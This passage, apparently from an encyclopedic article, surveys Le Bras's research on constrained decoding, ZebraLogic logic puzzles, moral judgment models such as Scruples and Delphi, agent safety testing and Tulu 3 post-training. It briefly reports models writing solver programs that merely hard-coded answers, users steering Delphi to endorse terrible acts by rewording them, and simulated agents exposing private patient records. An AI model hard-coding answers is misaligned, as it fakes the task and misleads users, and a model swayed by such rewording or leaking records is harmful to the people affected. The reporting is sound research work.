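Constraints reappeared in Le Bras's papers in 2020, as conditions on the text a language model writes. For example, a recipe for steak with garlic and soy sauce should mention all three ingredients and not add pork. In *NeuroLogic Decoding*, Lu, West and colleagues (2020) found that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, still added ingredients it had not been given, even after training on hundreds of thousands of recipes. Their method, NeuroLogic, changes how a program picks words from the model's predictions without changing the model itself.

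The user states the conditions as a logical formula, such as "('steak' or 'beef') and 'garlic' and not 'pork'". Ordinary beam search builds a text word by word and keeps only the few most probable versions at each step. NeuroLogic adds the conditions to this search. It drops any version that has permanently broken a condition, for instance by using "pork". A version without "garlic" can stay, because the word may still come. The program then groups the surviving versions by the conditions they have met and keeps the best from each group. Without the groups, versions that meet the easy conditions early would crowd out the rest, and the hard conditions might never be met.

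One test gave the model a few everyday words, such as "dog", "frisbee", "catch" and "throw", and asked for a sentence that uses them all. GPT-2 trained on this task included 82.2 percent of the required words with ordinary beam search and 97.7 percent with NeuroLogic. Without that training, the share rose from 8.3 percent with beam search to 96.0 percent with NeuroLogic. An earlier method could also enforce required words, but its running time doubled with each extra condition. NeuroLogic needs about as many calls to the language model as ordinary beam search, however many conditions there are.

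NeuroLogic could include every required word and still produce a poor sentence. Given "cut", "piece", "use" and "wood", it produced "Piece of wood used for cutting." *NeuroLogic A*esque Decoding* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2021) improved the method by looking ahead. Before choosing a word, the program has the model continue the sentence a little way and checks whether the missing words become more likely. If a sentence has to include "snow", "summer" may be the more probable next word, but the program picks "winter" because it makes "snow" more likely later on. The name comes from A*, a classic search algorithm that also looks ahead, by adding an estimate of the remaining distance to the distance already covered.

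With the same four words, the new version produced "A man cuts a piece of wood using a circular saw." The share of required words used was already near 100 percent and barely changed, but human raters preferred the new version's sentences. The extra predictions take computing time, and the researchers tried only the least computationally demanding form of lookahead for GPT-2 without practice. The paper lists most of its authors, including Le Bras, alphabetically.

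### ZebraLogic

In 2025, Le Bras and his colleagues gave language models the kind of problem he had once given to solvers. Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025), in *ZebraLogic*, generated 1,000 logic-grid puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which house and what they drink or do for fun. In one of them, Eric, Peter and Arnold live in a row of three houses. Each has a different drink (milk, water or tea) and a different hobby (photography, cooking or gardening). There are six clues:

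- Arnold is not in house 1.
- Eric drinks milk.
- The photographer is not in house 1.
- The cook lives directly to the left of the milk drinker.
- Arnold drinks water.
- The milk drinker is not in house 2.

Someone lives to the left of the milk drinker, so Eric can't be in house 1. He isn't in house 2 either, so he must be in house 3, and the cook is in house 2. Arnold must then be in house 2, and Peter, the tea drinker, in house 1. Since the photographer is not in house 1, Peter is the gardener and Eric is the photographer.

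To make a puzzle, the program starts from a random solution and lists every clue that is true of it. It then removes clues at random while a SAT solver checks that only one solution remains. Because the puzzles are new, models are less likely to have seen the answers in training. The program can also make puzzles of any size, which lets the researchers control the difficulty.

They measured difficulty in two ways. The first is the number of possible arrangements. Each attribute can be distributed over N houses in N! = N × (N − 1) × … × 1 ways, so a puzzle with M attributes has (N!)^M arrangements. The example has 6³ = 216, while a puzzle with six houses and six attributes has about 1.4 × 10¹⁷. But a large puzzle can be easy if its clues lead directly to the answer, so the second measure is the average number of conflicts over 32 runs. A conflict occurs when Z3 reaches a contradiction and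 has to back up. A puzzle with no conflicts usually needs only step-by-step deduction. In general, these puzzles are at least as hard as completing a partly filled Latin square, the kind of grid Le Bras had studied at Cornell.

The table lists some of the models and the percentage of puzzles each solved completely. Small puzzles have fewer than a thousand arrangements, medium ones fewer than a million, and large ones fewer than ten billion.

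| Model | All | Small | Medium | Large | Extra large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 81.0 | 97.2 | 92.1 | 78.0 | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.7 | 98.4 | 95.7 | 73.5 | 28.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.2 | 84.7 | 28.9 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 32.6 | 81.3 | 22.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.8 | 39.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The comparison slightly favors o1 because the researchers ran it three times and took the best result, but that can't account for a gap this wide.

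Lin and colleagues called the fall in accuracy the "curse of complexity" and tested ways to reduce it. Larger models helped on small puzzles but hardly at all on large ones. Repeated attempts helped much more if someone could pick out the right answer. GPT-4o solved 31.7 percent of the puzzles in one try and 69.1 percent in at least one of 128 tries, but choosing its most common answers raised its score to only about 38 percent. Longer reasoning worked best. An early version of o1 wrote roughly ten times as much hidden reasoning as GPT-4o, and it wrote more on harder puzzles until its output leveled off at puzzles with about 30 conflicts.

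According to the paper's abstract, the results for large language models (LLMs) suggest "inherent constraints in current LLM reasoning capabilities". Newer models have weakened that conclusion. *MultiZebraLogic* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3-mini solved 88 percent of the large puzzles, ten percentage points more than o1. *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (2026) reports that o3-mini, with more reasoning effort, solved 91.7 percent of the whole set, the top score on the official leaderboard in June 2026. That version of o3-mini dates from January 2025, so the leaderboard probably understates what current models can do. The number of possible arrangements grows so fast with puzzle size that any model with a fixed amount of reasoning will fail at some size, as will any solver with a fixed amount of time.

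Irrelevant clues can make a puzzle harder without changing its size. *MultiZebraLogic* found that adding them lowered o3-mini's accuracy by about 15 points on puzzles of one size.

*From Natural Language to Exact Cover* reports the best result on ZebraLogic. Its method divides the work much as Euclid did. A language model translates the clues into a formal problem, and a solver finds the answer. With a fairly small model, this method solved 97.9 percent of the puzzles. On a new, harder set, the best combination solved about 85 percent.

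In another 2025 paper, Rikhil Amonkar, May Lai, Le Bras and Li Zhang tested six models on four kinds of real-life constraint problems. The models did better when they solved the problems directly than when they wrote programs for a solver. The programs were often the weak point, and some simply contained a hard-coded answer.

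## Moral judgment, agent safety and open post-training

### Scruples

Common sense includes knowing what other people will find acceptable. *Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) studies this using 32,766 anecdotes from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did or might do and ask whether they are in the wrong. The anecdotes came with 626,714 judgments from other users. The project belongs to descriptive ethics, which studies what people judge to be right or wrong rather than what is right or wrong.

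Users can blame the story's author, someone else, everyone or no one, or ask for more information. One author had closed the door on an insurance salesperson before he could speak, and all seven users who voted blamed the salesperson. Users disagreed about many other stories, so the researchers had models predict how the votes would divide.

Even an ideal forecaster will make mistakes when people disagree. Suppose 60 percent of a community would blame the author of a story and 40 percent would blame someone else. A forecaster who knew this would predict that the author gets the blame, but if only three people vote, the majority will blame the author 65 percent of the time (0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648).

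Nobody knows the true percentages, so Lourie and colleagues estimated them from each story's votes and the pattern of agreement in the whole dataset. This works like adding a few imaginary votes to the real ones. If a story has seven votes to none, adding one imaginary vote to each side gives an estimate of 8/9, or 89 percent, instead of 100. To estimate the best possible score, they then averaged the ideal forecaster's score over all the percentages that were plausible given the votes. In simulations where they knew the right answer, this estimate was off by at most 3.1 percent.

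The researchers also made 10,000 pairs of short actions from the anecdotes and asked crowd workers which action in each pair was less ethical. In one pair, all five workers thought it worse to tell a mother and grandmother to keep a toddler quiet in a library than to put parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and give each possible answer equal weight.

| | Anecdotes | Pairs of actions |
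|---|---|---|
| Best model | 0.305 | 0.783 |
| People | 0.490 | 0.804 |
| Estimated best possible | 0.707 | 0.846 |

The best model nearly matched people on the pairs but was far behind on the anecdotes. Lourie and colleagues concluded that the difficulty came more from following a complicated story than from making basic moral judgments. They also changed the models' output to show whether a prediction of 50 percent reflects uncertainty about what people think or confidence that they are evenly split.

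The paper warns that one community's norms may be inappropriate for another, and that nobody should deploy its models without careful evaluation.

### Delphi

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) introduced Delphi, a moral judgment model that Le Bras and his colleagues made available to the public. Delphi gives a short verdict on any situation a user describes. A journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), added newer comparisons and a hybrid system. Le Bras is fourth of the 18 authors on the journal version.

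Le Bras does not appear to have given a solo interview or talk, or written a post alone, about AI ethics or safety. According to the 2025 paper's list of contributions, Liwei Jiang led the design and development, while Le Bras and Chandra Bhagavatula built the first prototypes and ran the first experiments. Le Bras later helped collect training data for an improved version.

The team trained Delphi on the Commonsense Norm Bank, 1.7 million judgments assembled from existing datasets. About 1.5 million came from Social Chemistry, a collection of everyday social rules. The rest came from a dataset of offensive posts, a set of clear-cut moral cases, and Moral Stories, of which Le Bras is second author. The team started from UNICORN, the model that had done very well on WinoGrande, which Le Bras had also worked on.

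Users can enter a statement, a situation or a question into Delphi. For a statement, it returns agreement or disagreement and a short reply, such as "no, women can" in response to "women cannot be scientists". For a situation, it returns one of three classes (good, bad, or up to the individual) and a phrase such as "it's rude".

Small changes in a situation can reverse Delphi's verdict. It answers "it's good" to "helping a friend" but "it's bad" to "helping a friend spread fake news". A program that looked only for approved words like "helping" would get the second one wrong. To teach Delphi such differences, the researchers combined actions with circumstances and intentions in the training data. This seems to have worked, since a version trained on a mixture of simple and more complex situations scored 89.7 percent, while one trained on seven times as many examples, all simple, scored 87.1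 percent.

For the main test, crowd workers checked answers to 1,000 examples that Delphi had not seen in training. Three workers judged whether each answer was plausible, and the majority decided.

| Model | Answers judged correct |
|---|---|
| Delphi | 92.8% |
| GPT-3, given examples first | 82.8% |
| GPT-4, no examples | 79.5% |
| GPT-3.5, no examples | 79.4% |
| GPT-3, no examples | 60.2% |

Jiang and colleagues took the gap as evidence that general training does not give a model a full grasp of human moral judgment. The test favors Delphi, though, because the questions come from the same collection as Delphi's training data. Giving GPT-3 a few examples raised its score by more than 20 points, so part of its disadvantage probably came from having no indication of what kind of answer the researchers wanted. All the OpenAI models in the table are also several generations old.

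### What users of the demo found

Ai2 opened a public demo of Delphi in October 2021 and reported millions of inputs in the first few weeks. Users soon found answers that were hard to defend. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi's answer was "okay" for spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children and became negative only at $15 billion. The article also reports that users could easily get racist, sexist or pro-genocidal answers.

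A press report in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI systems, found many of Delphi's distinctions sensible but noted that its sensitivity to wording made it easy to manipulate. Adding a good purpose to the description of a terrible act could make the act look acceptable. The researchers knew of similar weaknesses. In Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*, they say that being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light, an example of the unlawful acts Delphi struggled to judge.

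The team also tested Delphi for bias by combining 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people, in statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3 percent of the statements overall, but about 6 percent of those about people's wealth or class. When the statements said that people *should* have the right, the overall error rate fell to 0.2 percent. Some of the errors may therefore reflect the world as it is, since many poor people own no property.

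Delphi's answers about other cultures were not always accurate. It rated greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek as normal in France and rude in Vietnam, but it rated eating with the left hand as normal in India, where many people find it offensive.

The researchers tried two remedies. For Delphi+, Le Bras and Jiang had crowd workers correct Delphi's answers to about 78,000 questions from the demo, and the team added the results to the training data. This roughly halved the error rate on the rights test, to 0.7 percent.

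The other remedy, Delphi-Hybrid, returned to the kind of constraint solving Le Bras had studied at Cornell. He was one of its advisers. It works as follows:

1. A program rewords the situation in several ways and splits it into parts. "Performing genocide if it creates jobs" contains "performing genocide" and "creating jobs".
2. Delphi judges the situation, the rewordings and the parts. Separate rules, based on ten moral principles from the philosopher Bernard Gert, add their own verdicts. One principle is "do not kill".
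3. The program marks every pair of verdicts that conflict.
4. A solver chooses which verdicts to keep. It earns 3 points for keeping a verdict on the whole situation or a rewording, and 1 point for keeping one on a part or from a rule. It earns another point for each conflict it removes by dropping a verdict.
5. The majority of the remaining verdicts decides.

Suppose Delphi accepts the genocide example as first worded but rejects two rewordings, and two rules also reject the example. Keeping all five verdicts scores 3 + 3 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 11 points. Dropping the first verdict leaves 8 points but adds 4 by removing four conflicts, for a total of 12, so the solver drops it and the final answer is negative. The hybrid was 3.7 percent more accurate than Delphi on difficult questions from the demo but 2 percent less accurate on ordinary ones.

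### Describing and prescribing

Other researchers thought that no such remedy could be enough. In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) called models like Delphi "unsafe at any accuracy". Their main objection was to treating common opinion as a guide to what is right. A crowd's average guess of an ox's weight can come close to the truth because the ox has a weight that anyone can check, but moral questions have no such measurement. A model that learns the majority view will also learn the majority's prejudices, such as those against Roma in parts of Europe.

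Moral views also change because people challenge the majority, as opponents of slavery did. A user can't argue with Delphi, and it is unclear who would be responsible for harm its answers caused. Talat and colleagues preferred to make technology safer directly, as with seat belts, which protect people without any understanding of ethics.

Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi predicts people's judgments and does not prescribe a moral truth. They say publishing the Norm Bank does not mean endorsing its contents, and that Delphi is not ready to guide everyday decisions. They also argue that learning from many people's views leaves less room for the researchers' own values than choosing a few principles would.

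Talat and colleagues had anticipated this defense. They argued that moral judgments are claims about how things ought to be, so any model that produces them is prescriptive. This goes too far, since "most Americans we asked would call this rude" describes an opinion, even when a computer produces the sentence. But Delphi's output was only "it's rude", with no indication of whose opinion this was or how many people disagreed. Yet *Scruples* had already shown that a model could predict how a particular community's votes would divide.

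The reply therefore holds for the Norm Bank and for tests of how well Delphi predicts its contributors' judgments, but not for the demo as it first appeared, when Delphi's answer to a user who asked about having an abortion was "you should". The researchers then changed the site so that Delphi "speculates" where it used to "say". They also added a warning that "model outputs should not be used for advice for humans" and required users to accept terms before asking anything. These changes made the demo's purpose clearer, but the verdicts still appeared without any indication of whose judgments they reflected or how much those people agreed.

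The remedies are even harder to defend as purely descriptive. In the rights test, the researchers counted every denial of a right as an error, whatever the crowd workers believed. That is sensible for a public system, but it is a moral standard the researchers chose. They acknowledge that the hybrid adds top-down principles, drawing on the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that ethics should start from people's considered judgments but correct them where they conflict with justice.

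### Whose judgments the models match

Even as a description, Delphi covers a limited group, mainly educated white crowd workers in the United States. Le Bras helped measure the effect of this limit in *NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023). The study collected 16,299 judgments from 1,096 volunteers in 87 countries and compared them with two datasets and five models, including Delphi. The paper credits Le Bras and three coauthors with equal contributions.

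For the part that included Delphi, 612 volunteers rated the social acceptability of 300 situations from Social Chemistry, Delphi's main source. The researchers averaged the ratings within each group and calculated their correlation with the dataset's labels and the models' answers. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect positive linear relationship, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

| Group | Ratings | Social Chemistry | Delphi | GPT-4 |
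|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grew up in English-speaking countries | 8,289 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Grew up in Baltic countries | 140 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Grew up in Latin America | 281 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| College-educated | 4,489 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| White | 3,102 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Black | 465 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Aged 20–30 | 4,066 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

Santy and colleagues found that the datasets and models matched Western, white, college-educated and younger people best overall. Delphi showed this pattern less strongly than its source data, and by country it most closely matched people from the Baltic states.

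Group size complicates the comparison. Volunteers from English-speaking countries gave about 28 ratings per situation, so one person's unusual opinion hardly affected the average. Latin American volunteers gave fewer than one per situation, and data this noisy tends to lower a correlation even when two groups hold the same views. Some of the gaps may therefore be smaller than they look. Delphi's Baltic result is based on only 140 ratings. The volunteers had also all chosen to take an online test. According to the paper, people within a group differ too, so demographics are only a rough guide to anyone's values.

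The 2025 Delphi paper cites this study when it acknowledges that Delphi matches some cultures less well, including those of non-English-speaking countries.

### Agents and open training methods

Later work turned from models' statements to their actions. *HAICOSYSTEM* (2024), on which Le Bras is 11th of 12 authors, tests AI agents, which are models that can use tools as well as talk. In one scenario, the agent has access to a hospital's patient records and the user tries to see another patient's file. The researchers ran 1,840 simulated exchanges over 92 scenarios in areas such as health care, finance and education. They found safety risks in more than half of the exchanges, and the risks were generally greater when the simulated user had bad intentions.

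Language models played both the agents and the users, and *HAICOSYSTEM* cautions that simulated users cannot fully replace real ones. The scenarios were also meant to bring out risks, so the result doesn't show how often agents fail in ordinary use. The agents ran on models from 2024 or earlier, which newer ones have superseded.

*Tulu 3* (2024) concerns post-training, which turns a language model that only predicts text into an assistant that follows instructions. Companies often publish little about how they do this. Nathan Lambert and 22 coauthors, with Le Bras 16th on the list, released their models, data, code and full method, and also reported what had not worked. They started from Meta's Llama 3.1 models and trained them in three stages:

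- **Supervised finetuning.** The model learns from prompts paired with good answers.
- **Direct preference optimization.** The model sees a better and a worse answer to the same prompt, and training makes the better one relatively more likely.
- **Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.** The model tries tasks whose answers a program can check, and gets a reward only when the check succeeds.

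In the third stage, if a question asks how many pens there are in four boxes of six, a response receives the reward if it ends in 24 but not if it ends in 26, however well written the explanation. No person or other model has to judge each answer, but the method works only where there is something definite to check, so it could not settle the stories that divided the Reddit forum in *Scruples*.

The finished models scored higher than Meta's own instruction-following versions of Llama 3.1, and higher than the smaller commercial models GPT-4o mini, from OpenAI, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, from Anthropic. Ai2 has since used the same three stages for its OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 models. In 2025 Le Bras co-wrote the paper on SciArena, an open platform where researchers compare models' answers to questions about the scientific literature and vote for the better one. The platform had collected more than 13,000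 votes on 23 models when the paper appeared.
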